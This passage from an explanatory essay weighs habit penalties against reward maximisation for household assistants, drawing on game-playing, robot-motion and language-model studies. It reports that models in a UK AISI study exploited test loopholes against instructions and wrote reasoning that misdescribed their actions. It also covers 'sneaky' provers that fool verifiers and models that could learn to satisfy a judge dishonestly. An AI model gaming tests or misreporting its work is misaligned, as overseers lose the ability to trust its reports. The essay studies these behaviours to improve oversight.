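The program played somewhat weaker moves itself to influence the weak players. Its average move reduced its team's chance of winning by 1.37 percentage points, against 1.16 for Leela's. But its partner's moves lost only 3.37 points on average, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner. Part of this gap came from setting traps for the opposing weak player, so not all of it reflects better cooperation.

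Hamade and colleagues tested the chess program only with computer partners, and its success depended on a suitable model of its partner. They paired it with models of 23 individual players but had it rely on a generic model of a player with a similar rating. Its median score fell to 53.3%, though it was still significantly ahead with 18 of the 23. When they replaced the weak, human-like partner with a conventional chess engine of similar strength but a very different style, programs designed for the human-like partner lost.

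### Whether a better partner model makes the penalty unnecessary

If an assistant knows how a person will respond to each of its actions, the expected reward of an action already accounts for any confusion the action would cause. Suppose an assistant orders ingredients every Friday and the person cooks. The usual dinner has a reward of 2. A new recipe has a reward of 3 if the person cooks it and 0 if they don't, and they would cook it half the time. The new recipe's expected reward is 1.5, so an assistant with a correct model of the person orders the usual ingredients even without a penalty for departing from habit.

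Now suppose the assistant wrongly believes that the person would cook the new recipe 80% of the time. It expects a reward of 2.4, so it orders the new ingredients every week, but it gets only 1.5 on average. With a penalty with α at 1 and a default probability of 10% for the new ingredients, it would order them only 14% of the time and average 1.93, because the penalty compensates for the error in the partner model.

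But the same penalty reduces the reward when the model is right. If the assistant knew the person would cook the new recipe 90% of the time, it could earn 2.7 a week without the penalty but only 2.13 with it. A correct model would also predict when someone could get used to a change. If four Fridays of practice raised the chance of cooking the new recipe from 50% to 95%, the household would lose 2 in total over those weeks and gain 0.85 every week afterwards. An assistant that plans for the long term would make the change, but a fixed penalty would keep discouraging it.

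The argument that familiarity follows from reward maximisation is therefore right in principle. Hu and colleagues also concede that a best response is optimal if the human model is perfect. The chess results also show that a program with a decent partner model can give up some strength to suit its partner, without any penalty.

Records of people working with familiar partners contain little about how they react to unfamiliar ones, which is what the assistant most needs to know. In Hanabi, a model trained to imitate human players has no well-defined response to a convention that no human uses, so an agent trained with that model can learn conventions that work only with it. Real partners may be confused by these conventions or give up. More records of the same kind won't fix this, because they have the same gap. A penalty for departing from familiar behaviour keeps the assistant near situations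 covered by the data behind its partner model.

The driving studies suggest that the penalty matters less as agents get more experience of the partners they will meet. Cornelisse and Vinitsky also trained cars directly among replayed human drivers, using only 200 scenes. Adding the penalty reduced these cars' collisions on new scenes from 19.5% to 11.4%. In the larger 2026 study, cars trained among replayed drivers had at-fault collision rates of 0.2–0.3% with such drivers, compared with 0.6–0.7% for cars trained by regularised self-play. Their rates rose to 0.8–1.2% among copies of themselves, so they had partly specialised in partners who never react.

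If people value familiar behaviour for its own sake, even an assistant with a perfect model of its partner wouldn't provide it unless its reward included familiarity. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) found that a Hanabi team's final score only weakly predicted how much the human player liked the AI. The study advises developers to maximise performance and also to have the AI avoid actions that people may see as irrational. A household assistant might likewise get the shopping right every week but leave the person uneasy about what it will do next.

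Both reasons for familiarity depend on what the person expects from the assistant, which may differ from how they act. On the road, human driving is a reasonable guide to what people expect because everyone has the same role. At home, someone who never compares prices may expect their assistant to do so every week, and would be surprised if it copied their habit of ordering the usual basket.

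## Whether human-like behaviour is easier to oversee

Anyone who relies on an assistant needs to notice when it goes wrong. An assistant that behaves much as they would might seem easier to oversee, because they know what normal behaviour looks like. But this idea merges four properties that can come apart:

- Familiar behaviour is likely under human habit.
- Predictable behaviour is what an observer who knows the assistant's goal would expect.
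- Legible behaviour lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out.
- Checkable behaviour has results that an observer can judge.

In the weekly shop, ordering the usual basket is familiar and easy to check, but it reveals little about the assistant's goal. The assistant might be copying habit, avoiding risk or looking for low prices in a week with no bargains. Signing the annual contract is unfamiliar, but it makes the assistant's goal fairly clear, since few goals other than lower bills would explain it. Someone who knew that the goal was the lowest bills could also predict it. But it is hard to check, because the household may not know for months whether the contract was good.

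The argument for a habit-bound assistant is that it behaves as the person would, so they know what to expect, can therefore tell what it is trying to do, and can then judge whether it has done it well. Each of these links between the four properties can fail.

### Why a predictable reach can be hard to read

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) defines two of these properties for robots that reach for objects. Motion is predictable if an observer who knows the goal would expect it, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it from the movement.

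The model assumes that people expect efficient movement. Let C be the cost of a path, such as its length. A path's predictability is exp(−C), so the most predictable path is the cheapest one. If the robot has moved from its starting point S to a point Q, the observer gives each possible goal G the probability

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) · exp( V_G(S) − C(path so far) − V_G(Q) )

where V_G is the lowest cost of reaching G from a given point. A path's legibility is the average probability that the observer gives the correct goal along the way, with more weight on the early part. This is reward inference with the roles reversed, since the person is now inferring the robot's goal from its behaviour.

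In one example, a robot hand reaches for a green object with a red one beside it. The most predictable path goes straight to the green object, but a more legible path first bends away from the red one.

Suppose the objects are 10 cm apart and 40 cm in front of the hand, and a path's penalty is its length in centimetres. A quarter of the way along a straight reach for the object on the right, the observer assigns a 60% probability to that object being the target. If the hand instead swings out to a point 7 cm to the right, the probability is 90%. The whole path is then 2 cm longer, which makes it about a seventh as predictable as the straight one.

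### People watching robots

In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) tested this model online with 432 people. Participants watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human arm. Some rated how well each movement matched the one they had imagined, and others stopped the video once they knew the goal. Overall, predictable paths matched expectations better, by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, and people identified the goal sooner and more accurately with legible paths, though both effects were small.

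The robot HERB's predictable path didn't match people's expectations any better. The researchers asked five more people how they thought it would move, and each imagined something different. One thought its hand was so big it would have to go around the other object, another expected it to be more careful than a human, and a third thought it would move one joint at a time. So people don't necessarily expect a machine to move as they would, which weakens the link between familiar and predictable behaviour.

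Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested the link between predictable and legible behaviour in person. Eighteen people filled tea orders with a robot. The robot reached for a coloured cup, and the participant had to work out which one and fetch the matching ingredients. When the cups were close together, participants identified the right one 33% faster with legible motion than with predictable motion. When the cups were far apart, there was no difference. Total task time didn't fall significantly, partly because some people looked back to check their guess.

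Participants also tended to rate the legible motion as closer to what they would have expected. But when 16 other people watched videos without coordinating with the robot, about 70% of their choices favoured the predictable motion. The first group seems to have mistaken motion that was easy to work with for motion they had expected. A household that reports its assistant "does what we expect" could be making the same mistake.

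A robot can also exaggerate its movements too much. In another experiment, with 297 people, Dragan and Srinivasa found that legibility rose as they let the robot depart further from the predictable path, but only up to a point. When they then showed 90 people the first half of a movement, viewers were less confident about the goal with the loosest limit than with a moderate one, and more inclined to think the robot was heading for neither object. Limiting how far a robot departs from expected motion therefore helps keep it legible, even though the most expected motion isn't the most legible.

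### A habit penalty can hide the assistant's goal

Behaviour is legible only if different goals lead to different actions. A penalty that pulls every action toward the same default policy makes those actions more alike. With α at 1, the habit-bound assistant orders the usual basket 57.0% of the time if it believes the contract is worth 6 a week, and 57.6% of the time if it believes the contract is worth −100. That difference is too small for anyone to tell the two assistants apart by their ordinary orders.

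The first assistant signs the contract in about 1.1% of weeks, so a household that watched it for a year would have a 57% chance of seeing no sign of what it believes. An assistant with no penalty would try to sign in the first week, and a household that has to approve binding contracts would discover the mistake then. With the habit-bound assistant, the household would wait almost two years on average. The penalty still protects the household if nobody is checking, but here it makes checking less informative.

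Regular behaviour may also make people less attentive. Someone who has approved forty ordinary baskets in a row might start reading only one order in ten, and would then miss the contract nine times out of ten. This is a conjecture, since the robot studies didn't test whether familiarity reduces attention.

Measuring the assistant's average departure from habit is a poor way to find the departures that matter, as it was with the language-model teacher that fell silent. At α = 1, the assistant's extra purchases of cheaper substitutes add about five times as much to the KL divergence as the contract does, though the contract could do far more harm.

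The household could instead use the default policy to decide what to inspect. If the assistant had to ask before doing anything to which that policy gives a probability below 1%, a habit-bound assistant would ask about three times a year, and a maximiser would have to ask before signing the contract. Unusual acts would still stand out, which is one advantage of familiar behaviour, but the assistant would not be discouraged from unusual acts that are good. The rule would miss harm that builds up through ordinary acts, such as that done by the assistant that accepts slightly too few invitations.

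### Training for solutions that people can check

An observer can know exactly what an assistant is trying to do without being able to tell whether it has succeeded. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied this with school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They use "legibility" to mean that a reader can spot any errors, which is close to "checkability" as used here.

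A language model was first trained to get the right answers, with a small KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. It initially wrote in a style learned partly from human mathematics. As training went on, it became much more accurate, but it wrote longer solutions, solved the same problem several times over and eventually became mostly unintelligible.

Kirchner and colleagues recruited 75 people to judge whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. The judges were slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions than with the starting model's. So a weak penalty for departing from human-like writing did not keep the solutions as easy to check. A stronger penalty might have, but the researchers used the same small coefficient throughout.

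They then tried rewarding checkability directly, in repeated rounds:

1. A smaller model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The larger model, the prover, practises two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns reward for incorrect solutions that do so.
3. The next verifier trains on a mixture that includes these solutions, so it learns to catch more of the tricks.

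By the end of training, people could judge the helpful solutions about as well as those from the starting model, and many more of the solutions were correct. But the model was less accurate than the one trained only on correct answers, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. They say it may be avoidable if one model solves the problem and another turns its working into a readable proof.

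This training is hard to apply to a household assistant, mainly because it needs known correct answers. Maths problems have them, but nobody has a list of which annual contracts would suit a particular family. Training an assistant only to win the household's approval would be a poor substitute. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, people's judgements did not improve significantly, and the sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch over the rounds. Both findings come from a pilot with ten judges, which the researchers describe as potentially flawed because every judge saw the rounds in the same order.

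### Readable reasoning and the reference penalty

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so an overseer can read the reasoning as well as the answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the KL penalty toward a reference model as a way to keep a model close to a style the developer likes. But according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, developers of reasoning models often dropped this penalty to help the models learn. The lecture adds that regularisation is coming back as models use more tools, though in a form that limits drift from the policy that generated the training samples.

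A model's reasoning doesn't always stay readable. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) evaluated 14 models and found that three, R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then gave coherent final answers. The reasoning of Claude models was notably more readable. Since these models differ in many ways, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a penalty.

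Distance from a reference model is also a poor measure of readability. In *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, Julian H, RohanS and colleagues (2026) trained small models on maths problems and in some runs rewarded them for moving away from the reference. The models often solved the problem in clear language and then added a long string of nonsense, so their divergence was large even though a reader could still follow the solution.

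The opposite case is more worrying for oversight. *Preliminary investigation* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares training with and without the penalty. The researchers gave language models programming tasks that were nearly always too hard but contained loopholes, and told the models not to use the loopholes. The models learned to use them anyway, because passing the tests earned reward. The researchers then checked whether the models' written reasoning matched what their code did.

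One model was trained three times with the penalty and three times without it, and its reasoning was consistently less faithful with the penalty. In another model, about 70% of the reasoning was unfaithful without the penalty and nearly all of it was with the penalty. The researchers' leading explanation is that the reward changes the code, while the penalty pulls the reasoning back toward the reference model's usual style, which describes an honest attempt, so the reasoning looks familiar but no longer describes what the model is doing.

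UK AISI calls these results preliminary. The loopholes were simple enough to use without reasoning about them, and the researchers don't know how many developers use such a penalty. The study measured faithfulness rather than readability, so the penalty may still help keep reasoning in plain language. But an overseer who reads plain language that misdescribes an action may be worse off than one who sees gibberish and becomes suspicious.

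### Rewarding legibility directly

Dropping the penalty doesn't guarantee informative reasoning either. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that rewarding only correct answers doesn't ensure that the written reasoning influences the answer or lets a reader verify it. It recommends training for these properties directly.

The UK AISI researchers tried two remedies. Applying the penalty only to the code, not the reasoning, roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning. Penalising mismatches, as judged by another language model, made the reasoning almost entirely faithful, but the researchers worry that a model trained this way could learn to satisfy the judge without being honest. Unexpectedly, models that exploited loopholes with faithful reasoning showed about three times as much misaligned behaviour in other tests.

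The first remedy would keep a household assistant's actions close to habit without restricting its explanations in the same way. If the assistant proposed signing the annual contract, it could explain that it had estimated the contract's value from the person's liking for lower bills, and that the person had never signed anything similar. The person could then correct the estimate in a minute. If the explanation had to resemble the assistant's usual notes about groceries, it might leave this information out.

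An assistant can use unfamiliar methods and still produce results that are easy to check. If it sends a thousand price queries and returns the three cheapest offers, the person can confirm those prices, but they can't easily check whether it left out a better offer.

Each approach has drawbacks. Keeping the penalty in full gives up most of the possible improvement in the weekly shop if the contract is good, but it needs no model of the observer and still works when nobody is watching. Legible actions are slightly less efficient and depend on knowing what a particular person expects, which was difficult even when a robot was only reaching for a bottle. Explanations take time to read, and someone has to test whether they are true.

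For oversight, the evidence favours rewarding an assistant directly for being easy to understand and check, rather than relying on habit to make it so. But that evidence comes from short tasks with cups, sums and code, where the researchers knew the right answer. In a household, the person may have to judge an explanation without knowing the answer, and an assistant that is wrong about a contract could still give a very clear explanation.

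## How strongly to hold the assistant to the default

A designer who keeps a KL penalty has to choose the assistant coefficient α, which strongly affects what the assistant does. In the weekly shop, where β is 1, the assistant signs the annual contract in about 1% of weeks when α is 1 and in 97% when α is a third.

### Four rules for the coefficient

The simplest rule is to set α equal to β, so that the assistant imitates the person when it faces a single choice. Like any rule that fixes κ, this can be applied without knowing β. But it makes sense only if the assistant shares the person's limits, or if everything that holds the person to their habits is worth preserving. Someone who finds it exhausting to compare suppliers has a large β, so the rule forgoes the most benefit for the people an assistant could help most.

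A designer could instead fix κ at a higher value, so that the assistant always moves, say, twice as far from habit as the person does. This assumes that every departure from habit deserves the same amplification. If someone departs from their usual basket to buy healthier food, and also to buy expensive ready meals when they are tired, an assistant with κ = 2 exaggerates both departures.

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, show how a fixed exponent can go too far. They started with a small reasoning model and a version of it that further training had made more accurate and less wordy. They trained copies of the original toward blends of the two models, with the exponent setting the proportions. The table gives results on 30 competition maths problems.

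| Exponent | Accuracy | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 30.0% | 12,602 |
| 0.5 | 38.3% | 10,678 |
| 1 (further-trained model) | 37.5% | 8,520 |
| 1.5 | 41.3% | 8,091 |
| 2 | 37.5% | 7,441 |
| 5 | 31.3% | 6,297 |
| 10 | 29.6% | 6,004 |

With only eight attempts at each problem, the differences between exponents of 0.5 and 2 could be due to chance. By an exponent of 10, the gain in accuracy had disappeared, but the answers had kept getting shorter because the exponent amplified brevity as well as accuracy, even after brevity stopped helping.

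Another option is to set α according to how reliable the inferred reward is. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound that gives a coefficient of σ√(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the inferred and true rewards and σ is the spread of the inferred reward under the anchor policy. Because the coefficient includes σ, it scales with the inferred reward, so if the designer doubles β, both double. The bound applies to a chi-squared penalty on occupancy measures. Laidlaw and colleagues found it less clear how to set a KL coefficient, so they tried a wider range of values. The rule also requires knowing r, which habitual behaviour can't reveal for actions the person never takes, and it gives one coefficient for the whole reward function even if some estimates are much better than others.

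The last rule is to count only the part of the habit penalty that the person would still bear with the assistant's help. If that part is a fifth, then α = β/5. A designer could estimate the fraction by observing how the person's choices change with help. Suppose the commuter cycles on 45% of mornings, and on 80% once an assistant checks the weather and plans the route. With the default still at 10%, the reward difference must have grown from 2 to about 3.6 in units of β. If the help changed only β, it reduced β by 44%, so α should be 56% of the original β. The designer can calculate this fraction without knowing either value of β.

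This is the most principled of the four rules if the inferred reward is right, but it doesn't protect against errors in that reward. In the weekly shop, a remaining fraction of one fifth gives κ = 5, and the assistant signs the contract practically every week. A designer who uses this rule needs a separate safeguard, such as having the assistant ask before any binding commitment.

### Why choices don't reveal β

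As with the commuter's record, choices in one setting reveal only the ratio R/β. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) shows this for players in competitive games, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows it for sequences of choices. Recording more choices of the same kind therefore doesn't separate R from β.

Designers often pick a value for β themselves. According to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most current Bayesian methods for inferring rewards require one. In its tests on small grid worlds, slightly underestimating the demonstrator's rationality appeared better than overestimating it. Underestimating rationality here would mean choosing a β that is slightly too large. But that finding is about learning rewards, and applying it could be a mistake if the assistant's α is fixed, because the assistant then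 departs further from habit the more it overestimates β.

Money can provide a scale for reward. Let £1 have a reward of 1, and suppose the commuter's car park introduces a daily charge of £1. The log-odds of cycling should rise by 1/β, so the commuter will go from cycling on 45% of mornings to 69% if β is 1, but only to 58% if β is 2. Cycling was therefore worth £2 more than driving before the charge if β is 1, and £4 more if β is 2.

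This works only if nothing else changes when the price does. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) attaches the same condition to estimates of how travellers value their time. If the charge began in spring, better weather could explain some of the extra cycling. The commuter also has to notice the charge. If it appears on a monthly card statement that they don't read, their behaviour will barely change, and the assistant will wrongly conclude that β is very large.

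Other kinds of variation also have problems. Changing the size of a prize helps only if we know how much more people value the larger one. Liu, Gershman and Bari had to assume this in their laboratory study. Varying time pressure reveals only the factor by which β changes. If the commuter's departure from habit, measured in log-odds, halves when they are in a hurry, β has doubled, but it could have gone from 1 to 2 or from 5 to 10.

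### Coefficients in Hanabi and Diplomacy

Games also give a sense of scale because performance in them can be measured. In the card game Hanabi, Hu and colleagues modelled people with coefficients drawn from four equally likely distributions, centred on 1, 2, 5 and 10. They trained their assistant with a coefficient of 0.1, anchored to the same imitation of human players. The assistant's κ was therefore roughly 10 to 100. The formula for κ is only approximate here, because the assistant plans further ahead than the modelled players and picks the best move instead of sampling.

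These coefficients are in points of expected score. Suppose people make a certain move a thousandth as often as the usual one. A modelled player with a coefficient of 1 finds the two moves equally attractive when it expects the rare move to score 6.9 points more. With a coefficient of 10, the rare move would have to score 69 points more, which is impossible because a perfect game scores 25. The assistant needs the rare move to score only 0.7 points more.

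The search that Hu and colleagues added during play has a coefficient of 2. That search is anchored to the trained assistant rather than to human play, so the coefficient does not indicate a return to human-like caution.

The scores also show how hard it would be to estimate β for one player. Modelled players paired with each other averaged 21.81 points with a coefficient of 10 and 22.66 with a coefficient of 1. Judging by the reported standard errors, individual scores vary by about 2 to 3.5 points, so it would take dozens of games to tell these two coefficients apart, even if the model were correct. The human games in the training data averaged 15.88 points, so the model's scores are also a poor guide to an average player's β. Hu and colleagues avoided estimating their partner's coefficient during play by using a model trained on games from the whole mixture.

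In Diplomacy, Bakhtin and colleagues also used a range of coefficients. On most turns, their program models each player with a coefficient drawn from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and chooses its own moves with 0.0001. They found that a range worked better than a single value, and suggest that it may represent different playing styles and situations more robustly. The exact values may not matter much, since the two versions that played against people had lowest coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.01 in training and scored about equally well.

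Neither team fitted its coefficient to what human partners wanted. The large ratios worked in games with an exact score, where the assistant had no need to doubt the reward. A household assistant has to infer the reward, so it has less reason to use a κ of 100.

### What a large β implies

A large β suggests that the person is far from choosing what they value most, so an assistant could help more by departing from their habitual behaviour. But a large β also means that the person's behaviour depends only weakly on their values, so the assistant can infer less from it about which departures would help.

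To see how quickly the information disappears, let d be how much more cycling is worth to the commuter than driving. If they cycle with probability p, the model gives

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = ln( 0.1 / 0.9 ) + d/β

After n mornings, the estimate of the left side has a variance of about 1/(n·p(1 − p)). To solve for d, the assistant multiplies by β, which multiplies the variance by β². The precision of the estimate, meaning one over its variance, is therefore

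n · p(1 − p) / β²

As β grows, p approaches the default of 10% and p(1 − p) approaches 0.09, so the precision falls in proportion to 1/β². The table is for d = 2 and an assistant that has observed 100 mornings and knows both β and the default exactly.

| β | How often the person cycles | Gain per day from always cycling | Standard error of d | κ after allowing for the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
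| 1 | 45% | 1.10 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 23% | 1.54 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 14% | 1.72 | 1.43 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 12% | 1.76 | 3.08 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 10% | 1.79 | 16.4 | 0.7 |

The possible gain levels off at 1.8, since the person can't do worse than pure habit, but the standard error keeps growing. At β = 10, the commuter has a 23% chance of cycling on fewer than ten of the 100 mornings, in which case the assistant will infer that they prefer driving. The assistant would need about 23,500 mornings, or 94 years of commuting, to estimate d as precisely as at β = 1.

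The last column combines the two effects. Suppose that, before observing the commuter, the assistant expects d to be around zero, with a standard deviation of 2. The usual Bayesian correction multiplies the estimate of d by w = 4/(4 + SE²), where SE is the standard error. If α is 1, an assistant that uses the corrected estimate acts as though κ were w·β. As β increases, w·β rises to a peak of about 3.4 when β is near 6, then falls. So the assistant has reason to go further beyond the person as β approaches 6, and less far as β increases past it. With four times as many mornings observed, the peak would be at roughly twice that β.

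This correction can't protect a household from an assistant with no penalty. Shrinking d toward zero never changes which of two options looks better, so a maximiser still acts on the slightest evidence. That may be reasonable when the options carry similar risks and the assistant has about as much evidence on one as on the other. It is more dangerous in the weekly shop, where the evidence is uneven. If β is 10 and the person tries the new supplier twice in fifty weeks instead of once, the supplier's inferred reward rises by 10·ln 2, or 6.9. With β at 1, the same extra order would raise it by 0.69.

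The table compares people with the same values but different βs. If the assistant keeps the same record and only changes its belief about β, the estimate and its standard error grow together. The evidence that cycling is better than driving is then no weaker, but the estimated size of the difference becomes less plausible.

Economists often interpret β differently. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, people choose perfectly, and their behaviour looks random only because the observer can't see everything that affects it. A large β then means that the observer is missing a lot of information. So before treating a large β as room for improvement, the designer should check whether information the assistant lacks, such as the weather, explains the person's choices.

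### Different coefficients for different decisions

The coefficient can also vary with the situation. Bakhtin and colleagues raise their program's own coefficient a hundredfold, to 0.01, on the first turn of a Diplomacy game, so that its openings are more varied and more like people's. A household assistant could stay close to habit in its first few weeks, while the person is learning what to expect from it.

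Reversibility is a stronger reason to vary α. Suppose the assistant has to take the same action every week, and an action with default probability π0 incurs a penalty of α·ln(1/π0). With a single α, the new supplier is never the best choice, because it beats cheaper substitutes only if α is below 0.34 and the annual contract only if α is above 0.65. If the designer sets α to 0.1 for ordinary purchases and 1 for binding commitments, the new supplier has a net value of 2.5, compared with 1.8 for substitutes and −3.2 for the contract. The household then gets most of the benefit of a low α without being bound by the contract. If the contract really is worth 6, the household loses about 3 a week until the assistant asks.

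Someone has to decide which actions are reversible, though, and the label can be misleading. Cancelling one delivery is easy to undo, but a supplier may drop a household that cancels four in a row.

A designer could also vary α by person. Hu and colleagues suggest adapting the regularisation to each player over repeated games. A household assistant could similarly adjust α based on how the person responds to its suggestions, which would be better evidence for choosing α than β alone. How much someone relies on habit in one activity only partly predicts how much they rely on it in another, so the assistant would need to learn about their shopping and their social life separately.

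### Letting the person set it

Decoding-time realignment, the blending method described earlier, lets developers change the strength of a penalty after training. Liu and colleagues suggest that the strength could depend on the user or the task. In one example, they asked how to make a fake credit card. The blend produced instructions with the exponent at 0, a warning against the idea at 1, and a warning that began to lose coherence at 10. The method has to run both the original and the trained model, which doubles the time and memory needed.

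Zhu and colleagues combined both models into one by adding an adjustable layer, so a user can change the strength during use. Their results show that a user who judged the model by its first answers might turn the setting up too far. Raising the exponent from 1 to 2 in one chat model increased its win rate on a set of difficult prompts from 45.1% to 50.3%, but lowered its score for answering follow-up questions from 6.70 to 5.58. That score was 7.01 before this training.

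A household could have the same trouble. If the setting controlled κ, moving it from 1.5 to 2.5 would raise the weekly chance of signing the contract from 9% to 85%, and the person could not tell this from an ordinary week's shopping. A preview would help. It would show what the assistant would have done over the past year at each setting and which of those actions it could not have undone. The person could then choose a loose setting for groceries and a strict one for contracts or invitations from friends.

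Many people will never change the setting, given how often people keep a default health plan, so they will be left with the developer's initial value. The assistant shouldn't recommend a change, because a looser setting always looks at least as good when judged by the reward the assistant has inferred, even when that reward is wrong.
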